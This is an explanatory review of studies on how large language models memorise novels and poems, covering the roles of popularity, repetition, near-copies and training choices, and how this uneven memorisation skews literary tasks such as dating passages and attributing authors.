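GPT-4 and ChatGPT are only two models, both from one company. Zhang and colleagues ran the same 57,100 name cloze passages through seven open models, including three from Mistral, and compared the scores with the match counts Chang's team had collected. Unlike the earlier analysis, theirs did not split the books at 1928.

The pooled correlations are between 0.46 and 0.55 for GPT-4, depending on the source of the counts, and between 0.36 and 0.44 for ChatGPT. They are between 0.23 and 0.31 for Mixtral, the largest Mistral model tested, around 0.1 for OLMo 7B and Llama 2 7B, and roughly zero for the two Pythia models.

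Popularity may predict the open models' scores less well because those scores are so low. GPT-4 guessed 6.8% of the names overall, ChatGPT 2.5%, the Mistral models just under 1%, and the rest between 0.01% and 0.27%. A model that gets almost every book's names wrong gives almost every book the same score, which leaves little variation for web prevalence to predict. Nearly all the models still scored highest on *Alice*, and they did better on science fiction, fantasy and out-of-copyright novels than on the groups at the bottom of the GPT-4 table.

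Extraction coverage is a better measure for comparing individual books because it is calculated from the whole text instead of 100 passages. Cooper and colleagues, who studied 200 books and 14 open models, contrast the first Harry Potter novel with Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel with far fewer readers. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is about 96%, but coverage of *Sandman Slim* is under 0.4% for every model in the study.

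Pythia 12B, a smaller model that also trained on Books3, memorised almost nothing of either book. At a threshold of 1%, its coverage is 0.40% for *Harry Potter* and 0.34% for *Sandman Slim*. Because it memorised so little, fame made almost no difference, and the same effect flattened the correlations for the weaker open models.

Large models can differ greatly in how much of the same famous book they memorise. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the 100 titles that Cooper and colleagues drew at random, coverage is 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67B model. The models are of similar size and the book's popularity is the same for all three, so the differences must come from the companies' choices, such as which copies they included and how often they trained on them. Popularity helps predict which books a given model will have memorised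 best, but not how much of any one book it has memorised.

Well-known works are not always heavily memorised either. Cooper and colleagues found that no model had memorised effectively any of *M. Butterfly*, David Henry Hwang's prize-winning play, or Graham Greene's *The Third Man*, whose film version is a classic. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* falls in between, with coverage of about 12.5% for Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, although Meta, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek had trained them separately. Both stretches contain famous quotations, which the researchers confirmed are repeated on many websites. In this case memorisation follows the popularity of individual passages rather than of the whole book, so a model can memorise a novel's best-known lines without the chapters around them.

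Two studies compare how well models memorise books with how many ratings the books have on Goodreads. Ma and colleagues took 32 Gutenberg books and gave a version of Llama 3.1 70B passages of 500 tokens from each. They scored how many words the model's next 30 tokens shared with the book's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the median for each book. The correlation between a book's median score and its number of ratings was 0.5. The highest scores were 0.95 for *The Communist Manifesto*, 0.91 for *Alice* and 0.76 for *Romeo and Juliet*. The *Manifesto* is short and many political sites host it in full, so it probably has more copies online than its number of Goodreads ratings would suggest.

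Fourteen of the 32 books have hundreds of thousands of ratings or more, and most of the others have fewer than a thousand, so 0.5 mainly reflects the difference between famous and obscure books. Some of the obscure books may not have been in the training corpus at all, which would lower their scores regardless of how often their text appears on the web. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.704 between Goodreads rating counts and memorisation across 81 in-copyright books, but other researchers dispute its measure of memorisation.

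### Poems and the Norton Anthology

Poems are a useful test of the link between popularity and memorisation because they are short enough to retrieve whole, and because poets often allow websites to publish single poems that are still in copyright. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) chose 240 English-language poems by 60 poets who published in the United States between the eighteenth and twenty-first centuries. The poets ranged from Emily Dickinson and Edgar Allan Poe to less famous writers such as Joel Barlow and Matthea Harvey. All had a Wikipedia page and at least four poems online.

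They asked four models for the full text of each poem and counted it as memorised if the output differed from the original by no more than 30% of its length in characters. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, returned 72 of the 240 with the best of three prompts, but only 26 when the prompt was just the poem's first line. Google's PaLM returned 10. Pythia and GPT-2, which their developers had not trained to answer questions, returned none.

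D'Souza and Mimno then tested which features of a poet predicted whether ChatGPT would produce their poems. They tried the poet's race, gender and century, the length of the poet's Wikipedia page, and whether the poet appeared in each of several editions of the *Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard textbook. Inclusion in the 1983 edition was the best predictor. Wikipedia length came next, but was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included all the editions and every category of race and gender in the calculation. Race and gender made no significant difference.

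ChatGPT's canon thus resembled that of an American poetry course from forty years earlier. The date deserves less weight than the researchers give it. They suggest that the 1983 edition's lead over later ones may reflect a lag between current taste and what the models have absorbed. But the 2005 and 2018 editions share 95% and 90% of the tested content with the 1983 one, so the difference depends on a few poets. The calculation also seems to treat the 240 poems as independent cases, although they come from only 60 poets, and each poet's four poems share the same race, gender, Wikipedia page and anthology record. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported significance levels imply.

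The finding that race adds nothing once anthologies are in the calculation is compatible with a large difference between groups. If anthology editors left out Black or Asian poets, a model that followed the anthologies would memorise less of their work too, but the effect would show up in the *Norton* variable. In the study, editorial selection predicted memorisation better than a measure of general public prominence did, which fits Chang's point about syllabuses.

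GPT-4 appears to have memorised more poetry than its predecessor. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) cite their earlier finding that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41% of a sample of poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. This figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's 72 out of 240, or 30%, because the poems and tests differed. Walsh and colleagues warn that both websites over-represent prestigious poems, so the share would presumably be lower for poetry as a whole.

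### Translations and poetry in other languages

Most of the evidence so far concerns English. Zhang and colleagues also built a name cloze test from 575 French books and gave it to several models. The two general-purpose models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, scored below 1% on every genre. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the French scores with web prevalence because there was too little memorisation to explain.

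Translations offer a different test, because a translated book keeps its fame and plot but not its original wording. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) matched passages from 20 English-language novels with the same passages in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They then machine-translated the English passages into Sesotho, Yoruba, Maithili, Malagasy, Setswana and Tahitian. They had searched for published translations in these six languages and found none, so the exact wording of the machine translations should not have been on the web before.

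The researchers also ran name cloze on more recent models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a check that the 2023 study lacked, they included novels published in 2024, too late to be in most of the models' training data, and accuracy on these was close to zero. On the 20 well-known novels, GPT-4o found the missing name in 38.6% of the English passages, 19.7% of the published translations and 6.3% of the new machine translations. Its score on the English passages is not comparable with GPT-4's 6.8% over 571 works, because all 20 novels are bestsellers or classics. The researchers also evened out how often each character appeared, so that a model could not score well by repeating one name.

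Web prevalence would predict the fall from English to published translation, since most books have fewer copies and quotations in Turkish or Vietnamese than in English. The 6.3% is more revealing because exact-match counts cannot explain it, as a new Tahitian sentence has no matches. When asked instead to name the book and its author, GPT-4o was right for 69.4% of these passages, compared with 92.3% in English. Even OLMo 2, whose developers reportedly trained it only on English, scored above 22% on this easier task in five of the six languages.

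Models can probably recognise such newly translated passages because character names survive translation. When the researchers hid the names, the average share of new translations that the models identified fell from 36.5% to 6.7%. In about 61% of wrong answers, the model named another popular book. A book's popularity in English can therefore help models recognise it in languages where nobody has published it, but through knowledge about the work rather than memorised text. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet compared their scores with how often each passage occurs in training data. Their study shows that models recognise famous books in many languages, but not whether they do better on the most famous of the 20 books.

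For poetry in another language, the best evidence comes from *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026). Hafez and Saadi are two of the most widely quoted poets in Iran, where people begin a couplet in conversation and expect the listener to finish it. *GhazalBench* tested models on 50 ghazals by each poet (a ghazal is a poem of rhyming couplets in a fixed metre). It gave models the poet's name and the first line of each couplet, and asked for the second. For comparison, it did the same with consecutive lines from 50 of Shakespeare's sonnets. A line counted as correct if no more than about a fifth of its characters were wrong.

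| Model | Hafez | Saadi | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 2.6% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | not tested | 96.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.7% | not tested | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | not tested | 6.0% |

The researchers sampled poems without regard to fame, so the high scores for Shakespeare cover both "Shall I compare thee" and sonnets that few people could quote. Hafez is a household name in Iran, as Shakespeare is in Britain, but only GPT-5.2 could complete more than a tenth of his couplets. Popularity among readers is clearly not enough for models to memorise a poet's work. Training on far more copies of English verse than of Persian could explain the gap, though the two languages and verse forms differ in other ways that might matter.

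The difference between Hafez and Saadi is harder to attribute to language, since both wrote ghazals in Persian and both are famous. GPT-5.2 completed 17 times as large a share of Hafez's couplets as of Saadi's. When it had to pick Saadi's second line from three options, with both wrong options also by Saadi and in the correct metre, it succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for Hafez and 33% for guessing. Some of those successes may come from a sense of which line fits the meaning, but the gap between the poets is so much smaller on this task that GPT-5.2 probably saw a good deal of Saadi and retained it too weakly to write it out.

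Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh consider unequal exposure a plausible explanation for these differences, but they could not confirm it because the companies do not publish their training data. An easy way to test it would be to count exact matches for the couplets on the Persian-language web, as Chang's team did for English novels. If Saadi's lines were about as common online as Hafez's, web prevalence would predict memorisation much less well for Persian poetry than it does for Victorian novels.

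## Why popular books are memorised more

The correlation between web prevalence and memorisation has several possible explanations. The model may learn the text directly from web copies. It may instead learn a novel mainly from a complete copy in a collection such as Books3. Reviews, study guides and essays about a famous novel may also make its sentences easier to retain. Popularity may be the common cause, because people copy, collect and discuss the books they read.

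### Popularity as a hidden common cause

Chang and colleagues, who reported the correlation for GPT-4, speculated that a book's popularity explains both its memorisation and its number of web copies. They did not argue that web copies cause memorisation. Their example was *Moby-Dick*, which many university libraries hold. A large training collection may contain several copies of the novel, academic journals that search engines don't index may quote it, and the public web has it both whole and in snippets. Its presence in all four places probably rises with its overall popularity, which nobody can measure directly.

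The researchers call this a latent causal graph, meaning a diagram of causes and effects in which at least one cause is hidden. Popularity is at the top, with an arrow to each of the four places where the novel's text accumulates. Arrows run from some of those places to the training corpus, depending on what the developer collected, and another runs from the corpus to memorisation. Outsiders can count only the web copies. If the graph is right, those counts would predict memorisation even for a model that had learned the novel entirely from a scanned library copy, because popularity increases both the number of web copies and memorisation.

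The graph may also help explain why the correlation is only about half as strong for books published after 1928. Copyright keeps the full text of popular modern novels off most public websites, but not out of libraries or pirated collections. Web counts therefore reflect the popularity of modern novels less accurately than that of older ones.

Popularity can affect a model only through text in the training corpus, and the other explanations differ over which text matters. They are hard to separate because a famous book usually has more copies, more editions and more commentary than an obscure one. But they make different predictions about the passages within a book, and about what would happen if a famous and an obscure passage appeared in training equally often.

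| What the model mainly learns the book from | Passages it should memorise best | Famous against obscure passage, with equal copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and quotations on the web | Those that people quote most | No difference |
| Full copies in book collections | No particular ones | No difference |
| Discussion of the book | Those closest to what people write about it | Advantage for the famous passage |

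### Repetition in the training corpus

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation, since each copy of a sentence moves the weights a little further in its favour.

In 2022, Katherine Lee and colleagues deleted exact repeats of 50 tokens or more from training data. This reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found the same year that the number of copies of a sequence predicts how often a model regenerates it, according to *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026).

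Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed measurements, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (weights), all trained on the Pile. A random sample of the Pile would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text, so they drew equal numbers of sequences at each level of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They gave a model everything except the last 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it produced them exactly.

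Each time the number of copies doubled, the share of sequences that the models completed rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. Similarly, a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 points. The models seldom reproduced sequences with only a few copies, but they did reproduce some, so removing duplicates reduces memorisation without ending it.

To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same sequences to OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

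GPT-4's name cloze scores fit the logarithmic pattern, at least for the few books with published match counts. The scores for *Huckleberry Finn* and *A Game of Thrones* differ by about seven points per doubling of Google matches, and those for *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games* by five to six.

These studies mostly used text as they found it, and much heavily repeated text is boilerplate such as software licences, which would be fairly easy to predict anyway. Exact counts also miss copies that differ by a word or a comma. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) therefore counted near-copies as well as exact ones in material such as emails and chatbot conversations, which it used to give small models extra training. It concluded that features based on duplication capture most of the memorisation. Its main experiments nevertheless remove the duplicates, to study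 the memorisation that repetition doesn't explain.

### Copies that don't quite match

Web copies of a book rarely match letter for letter. A Victorian edition has "to-day" where a modern reprint has "today", scanning software misreads letters, and readers who quote from memory change words. A researcher who searches for exact strings will treat each variant as unrelated text.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether a model does the same. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens, inserted each one ten times into a public-domain book, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then measured how well the model's probabilities separated the inserted sequences from similar ones that were not in its training data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten identical copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59.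 When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens changed, the score was still 0.87. With about a third of the tokens changed, it was 0.68.

In a later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the same three researchers (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much an altered copy of a text adds to memorisation compared with an exact copy. Across four models from different developers, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

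These near-copies are very common. The researchers searched part of SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 that differed by about a tenth, and more than 20,000 under a looser limit. Developers often delete exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but that would still leave thousands of near-copies. The earlier paper found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile, Carlini and colleagues' corpus, had at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens changed.

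Exact counts of a novel's wording are therefore too low, probably by different amounts for different novels. *Frankenstein* exists in many editions and scans, while most web copies of a recent thriller may come from the same e-book file. This undercounting may partly explain why the correlation between web prevalence and memorisation is loose. Liu and colleagues found that a model can even complete a text verbatim without having seen that exact wording in training, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set out to replicate this finding.

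### Discussion of a book

The data density hypothesis holds that a model performs better on a text when its training corpus contains a lot of similar text, even if none of it is a copy. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate this density for a given text. When they added paraphrases of test questions to a model's training data, the density around those questions rose and the model did better on them. For text from a model's original training, density also explained a significant share of the variation in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text.

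If the hypothesis holds for books, a century and a half of writing about *Jane Eyre* should help a model retain the novel's own sentences. The experiments with altered copies give some reason to doubt this. Shilov and colleagues had chatbots paraphrase their sequences, and each paraphrase was worth only 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy. The paraphrases that shared the most wording with the original were worth the most, so the effect seems to come mostly from shared words rather than shared meaning. A review or plot summary shares far less wording with a novel than a paraphrase does. The researchers caution that their models were small and already partly trained, and that meaning may count for more in larger ones.

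### Famous and obscure passages with equal copies

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a book's fame affects memorisation separately from its number of copies. The researchers trained models from scratch so they could control how often particular passages appeared. They took short passages from both frequently and rarely downloaded Project Gutenberg books and randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The rest of the corpus was filtered web text. Before training, they deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted material, so that stray copies would not distort the counts. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

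Popular books usually appear more often in training data, but random assignment made a passage from a much-loved novel as likely to appear 256 times as one from a book that hardly anyone downloads. Web pages in the rest of the corpus presumably still discussed the popular books more. Wei and colleagues expected this to aid memorisation, in line with the data density hypothesis.

A book's popularity made little difference. The models with 1 billion parameters memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well. The models with 8 billion parameters gave the popular passages slightly higher probabilities and reproduced slightly more of them. For models of this size, the number of copies matters far more than the book's fame, so they would memorise an obscure sermon with 256 copies much better than a page of a classic with four.

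The slight advantage for popular books appeared only in the larger Hubble models. It could grow with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the larger Hubble models. Llama 3 also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times Hubble's larger corpus, so its training data would have included far more commentary on famous books. The researchers used basic tests of memorisation and note that more sensitive ones might reveal a difference.

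A separate Hubble experiment suggests that a model gains more flexible knowledge of a person from varied descriptions than from repeats of one text. The team inserted invented biographies into the training corpus, either as exact repeats or as many different paraphrases. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at giving a person's details from the name alone than the one trained on exact repeats. Reviews and study guides may likewise teach a model who is in a novel without teaching it the novel's sentences. This would raise name cloze accuracy, which partly depends on knowing the characters, more than extraction coverage.

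### Quoted lines within a single book

A novel's overall fame can't explain why models memorise some of its passages more than others. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorised the same two much-quoted passages from *Beloved*. The researchers suggest that some of these models never trained on the whole novel and learned the quotations from other sources.

Llama 3.1 70B did train on Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and it retained much more than the lines that many websites quote. Extraction coverage of the novel is about 12.5% with 50-token prompts but almost 80% with 800-token prompts. Most of the book seems to be in the weights, but the model needs long passages of the text as prompts to reproduce most of it. It can reproduce the widely quoted lines from much shorter prompts.

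Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole in-copyright books, so it shows how much a model can memorise from web copies alone. The only parts of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* it reproduced were famous quotations from other people, and longer prompts revealed none of Coates's own prose. Model size doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that was trained on the book, reproduced parts of it.

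Quotations on the web were enough for a model to memorise the famous lines in these two books, but it seems to have needed a copy of each book to memorise the ordinary prose. This evidence separates the effect of copies from that of discussion less cleanly than Hubble does, because critics write most about the lines that readers quote most. Famous lines may also be easier to remember than ordinary prose, for both people and models.

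### Are the longest reproduced passages on the web?

Many of the passages that models reproduce from modern novels are missing from large collections of web text, which suggests that the models did not learn these novels from the web alone. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* took the 50 longest distinct passages that leading models had reproduced from each of 81 in-copyright books and searched for them in two corpora of filtered web text. Together, the corpora hold more than 8 trillion tokens, and they supplied training data for the open models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. About 61% of the passages had no exact match, as did about 90% of those longer than 150 words.

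The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or the large pirate library Library Genesis, which strengthened their suspicion that some of the models had trained on complete pirated copies.

Their second search weakens the argument considerably. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were missing, so most of the longest passages are on the web in a slightly different form. Long passages are bound to fail an exact search more often. If 1% of the words in a web copy differ in some small way, such as a curly quotation mark or a missing comma, only about 22% of 150-word passages will match exactly (0.99^150). In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, near-copies of this kind caused most of the memorisation that exact copies did.

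Finding 80 of the 81 books in pirated collections is also weak evidence, because those collections contain a large share of well-known modern books.

The missing 13% is harder to explain without full copies, though the two corpora don't cover the whole web. A passage that appears online only once or twice may also be too rare for a model to memorise from the web alone. The search therefore doesn't rule out either source, and models could have trained on both a pirated copy of each book and websites that repeat parts of the popular ones.

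That combination would explain why Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, although Books3 contains both. A single copy of each in a shared collection can't account for the difference, so it must come from something else, such as web copies or further editions in other collections. Chang's graph is consistent with both, since a popular book would have more of each.

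### What developers choose

The same number of copies can have different effects in different training runs. In Hubble, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised passages less strongly than those trained on 100 billion, because the extra text diluted the passages. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than the same number spread throughout training.

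Both findings suggest that models memorise famous books more. A model trains once or twice on a novel that has one copy in a book collection, and then on a huge amount of other text. Quotations from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* appear on many web pages, so they come up throughout training.

Developers can also weaken the effect of repetition by changing the training objective. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from the Swiss AI Initiative, which were trained so that they learned nothing from some of the tokens they read. The models did not memorise Gutenberg passages that their developers had inserted into the corpus up to 128 times.

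Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models usually memorise more of a given book than older ones of similar size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Between LLaMA 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Harry Potter* at the 1% threshold more than tripled, while coverage of *Sandman Slim* stayed below half a percent. The training corpus also grew roughly tenfold, and dilution alone should have reduced memorisation of both books.

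One possible reason is that a larger web crawl brings in more copies of *Harry Potter* but few of *Sandman Slim*. If so, the gap between famous and obscure books will tend to widen as training corpora grow. Meta may also have changed how it removed duplicates or how many times it trained on each book, and either change could have had a similar effect.

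## How unequal memorisation affects literary tasks

Literary scholars ask a model who wrote a passage and when, who is speaking or what happens in the plot, but they rarely ask it to recite a novel. Memorisation can change the answers to these questions in several ways, as a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* shows.

A model may answer a question about a novel by recognising the book and recalling a fact about it. For example, if the text mentions Elizabeth Bennet, the model may give 1813 as the publication date. Recall works for any question that has the same answer for the whole book, such as its date, author or genre.

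A model may also have trained on the passage itself or on commentary about it. This could help it answer a question about a single scene, such as how long Lady Catherine's visit lasts, because a study guide may contain the answer.

A model that doesn't recognise a passage may guess a famous work, author or character. This adds errors on obscure books and inflates scores on famous ones, because a model that answers "Dickens" whenever it is unsure will be right every time the passage is by Dickens.

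### Dating a passage

Chang and colleagues tested whether unequal memorisation carries over into research tasks. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 one random 250-word passage from each of their 571 works of fiction and asked for the year the work first appeared, allowing "uncertain" as an answer. They then compared the 10% of books with the highest name cloze accuracy for GPT-4 with the 10% with the lowest, about 57 books in each group. They measured the error for each book as the number of years between the model's answer and the true date, in either direction.

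| Model | Average error, best-known tenth | Average error, least-known tenth | No date given, best-known tenth | No date given, least-known tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 years | 14.5 years | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 3.3 years | 29.8 years | 4% | 9% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's average error, the range that probably contains the true average, runs from 0.1 to 1.5 years for the best-known books and from 9.5 to 20.8 years for the least-known. Across all the books the models dated, errors tended to be smaller when name cloze accuracy was higher, with Spearman correlations of −0.37 for GPT-4 and −0.39 for ChatGPT.

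An average dating error of 0.6 years is too small to come from language alone, since nothing in Austen's prose distinguishes 1813 from 1815. Chang and colleagues suggest that the models recognise the book and recall its date.

*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, offers a rough yardstick for how accurately a passage can be dated from its wording. Its developers trained a classifier to date short passages, using about 4,300 texts written between 1700 and 2020. On texts from 1831 to 1930 that it had not trained on, its error was 16.7 years. GPT-4's error on the least-known novels was similar, at 14.5 years, although the texts differ and the two studies may not calculate error in the same way. GPT-4 therefore seems to date obscure novels about as well as software that has only the wording to go on.

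The two groups of books differ in age, genre and text quality as well as in how well GPT-4 has memorised them, and Chang and colleagues did not control for these differences. Of the 22 works on which GPT-4 scored highest, 18 appeared before 1928, while the collections with the lowest averages consist almost entirely of later books. Science fiction and fantasy make up 12 of the 20 best-memorised books still in copyright. The older novels came from Project Gutenberg as clean digital files, whereas the researchers bought printed copies of all the others, scanned them and converted the scans to text with software that sometimes misreads letters.

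These differences could account for part of the gap, since scanning errors might make a novel harder to recognise and modern novels might be harder to date from their wording. But they can hardly explain GPT-4's near-perfect dates for the famous books. ChatGPT's result on the least-known books also looks like guessing. It was off by almost 30 years on average, whereas always answering 1972 would give an average error of 24 years if those books were spread evenly between 1924 and 2020.

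### Judging how much story time passes

Stored facts are much less useful for Underwood's question of how much time passes within a passage, because each passage has its own duration and encyclopedias don't list these. Memory might still help a little, since a model that has memorised a lot about a novel may have learned that the story covers a single day or that the text is mostly dialogue.

Chang and colleagues tested this on the same passages, using a prompt adapted from Underwood's. Annotators estimated how much time passes in each passage without knowing which book it came from or which group the book belonged to. The researchers then measured how closely GPT-4's estimates followed the human ranking.

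| Books compared | Best-known books | Least-known books |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom tenth | 0.50 (0.25 to 0.72) | 0.27 (−0.02 to 0.59) |
| Top and bottom fifth | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.63) | 0.46 (0.25 to 0.64) |

The figures are Spearman correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The difference between 0.50 and 0.27 is not statistically significant, and the intervals overlap heavily. The gap disappeared when the researchers doubled the number of books by comparing fifths.

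Only the dating experiment, therefore, shows a clear gap. The paper's introduction says that GPT models do better with memorised books on both tasks, which is more than the second result supports. Its later discussion says that any effect must be confined to the most memorised books. The second result doesn't rule out an effect, because with about 57 passages in a group, a moderate advantage for famous novels could easily go undetected.

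### Famous names in wrong answers

The same study looked for signs that models fall back on what they have memorised. The researchers collected equal numbers of the character names most closely associated with the 10% of books GPT-4 knew best and the 10% it knew least. For the remaining 80% of books, they looked only at the name cloze questions that each model got wrong.

The researchers compared the chance that a wrong answer came from the first list, which held names from memorised books, with the chance that it came from the second. The logarithm of the ratio was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, wrong answers were nearly four times as likely to come from the first list. When the researchers shuffled the names between the two lists at random, they almost never obtained a ratio as large.

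Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorised books "bleeds out into other narrative contexts", so a scholar who asks about a novel the model doesn't know well may get an answer that belongs to one it does. But their test doesn't show how often the model mistakes one book for another, because a model that simply guessed common names, such as Tom, Jane and Emma, would also favour names found in well-known English classics. The wrong book titles that Srivastava and colleagues collected, most of them other popular books, are clearer evidence of such confusion.

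### Naming the author of a sentence

A model that recognises a passage can also recall who wrote it. Scholars have long tried to identify authors from habits of style instead, usually with texts much longer than a sentence. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, tested language models on sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels, three by each of 27 authors, published in English between 1839 and 1937.

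Before any extra training, Llama 3 8B named the right author for 33% of the excerpts. The prompt, adapted from name cloze, asked for the author without listing candidates. Accuracy varied widely between authors. It was 88% for sentences by Charles Dickens and 1.3% for those by Marie Corelli, a very popular novelist of the 1890s whom few people read today.

Next they fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a particular task. They used 540 sentences from each of two novels per author, so Dickens and Corelli now had equal weight. The model went from about 4 to 188 correct out of 303 sentences for Corelli (62%), and from 268 to 134 out of 303 for Dickens (44%). It had already got 133 of those 134 Dickens sentences right before fine-tuning, so the extra training added almost no correct answers for Dickens and lost half of the earlier ones.

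Hicke and Mimno suggest that the model lost some memorised information during fine-tuning and used the freed capacity to learn authors that were new to it. This is plausible, but the first Dickens figure may also be inflated. The prompt required a guess, and a model that answered "Charles Dickens" for any Victorian sentence it couldn't place would score well on Dickens without recognising much of his writing. Counting how often the model attributed other writers' sentences to Dickens would show whether this happened.

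The researchers also checked whether accuracy rose with an author's popularity, measured by the length of the author's Wikipedia page. The Pearson correlation was 0.65 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning equally on every author, they found no significant relationship (p = 0.75).

An author's popularity still seemed to affect how the fine-tuned model reached its answers. The share of its correct answers that the untuned model had also got right tended to be larger for more popular authors, with a correlation of 0.58. Hicke and Mimno infer that the fine-tuned model may rely on memory for popular authors and on what it learned in fine-tuning for the rest.

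Results from a second model, Google's Flan-T5 XL, help separate style from recall. Before fine-tuning, it named the right author for only one of roughly 8,200 excerpts. Afterwards it was right more than half the time, so a model can learn to attribute sentences even if it has memorised almost nothing beforehand.

However, much of what both models learned was specific to particular novels. For two-thirds of the test sentences, the models had trained on other sentences from the same novel. On each author's third novel, which the researchers had kept out of training, both models scored roughly 24%, about 6.5 times as well as random guessing. Corelli's 62% therefore overestimates how well the model would recognise her in a novel it had never trained on.

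Identifying a passage's genre depends less on recognising the book. Hicke and Mimno gave the untuned models sentences from 30 novels and asked them to choose among fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. Llama chose correctly 57% of the time and Flan-T5 XL 44%, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Flan-T5 could name the author of almost none of these sentences, so it was probably relying on their wording and subject matter.

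### Where the wrong attributions go

When the fine-tuned models were wrong about an author, they tended to give the same few names, which Hicke and Mimno call scapegoats. The late Victorian novelist George Gissing was among the top two scapegoats for every language model they fine-tuned, although he has the sixth-shortest Wikipedia page of the 27 authors. In Chang's study, by contrast, errors leaned towards famous books. Hicke and Mimno proposed in an earlier study that models confuse famous authors with others less often because they start with more information about the famous ones.

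*Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found a similar concentration when models without fine-tuning for the task chose from a list of candidate authors. With fifteen candidates, most guesses went to a small subset, and several authors received few or none. Mixtral heavily favoured one author, while Google's Gemma spread its guesses over a small group. The concentration grew with the number of candidates, which fits the idea that models default to certain authors when a task gets harder. The study doesn't establish that fame determines which authors models favour, and Gissing is a reason to doubt that it always does.

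A score that penalises wrong guesses makes such habits easier to detect. *Open or Closed LLM for Lesser-Resourced Languages?* (2025) gave a Llama and a GPT model 1,000-character excerpts from 175 Greek e-books and asked who wrote them. For three of the 17 authors, Aeschylus, Tzouvalis and Amanatidou, both models had perfect precision, meaning that they never attributed someone else's work to that author. The study takes this as a sign that the models had trained on those authors. For five others, neither model made any correct attributions. Tzouvalis and Amanatidou are much less famous than Aeschylus, so fame can't be the only factor. Part of the explanation may be which free e-books were in the training corpus.

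### Quotations and the fame of their authors

Hicke and Mimno compared only 27 authors. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison of famous and less famous authors in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They built two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each, 5 to 30 words long and by about 3,000 authors, and asked 11 models who had written each one. They measured fame by the number of Google results for the author's name.

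Accuracy rose steadily with fame in every model. The relationship was closest in the strongest models, probably because the weakest got so few answers right that their accuracy varied little. Even the strongest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right author for only about 25–27% of the quotations in one set and about 21–23% in the other.

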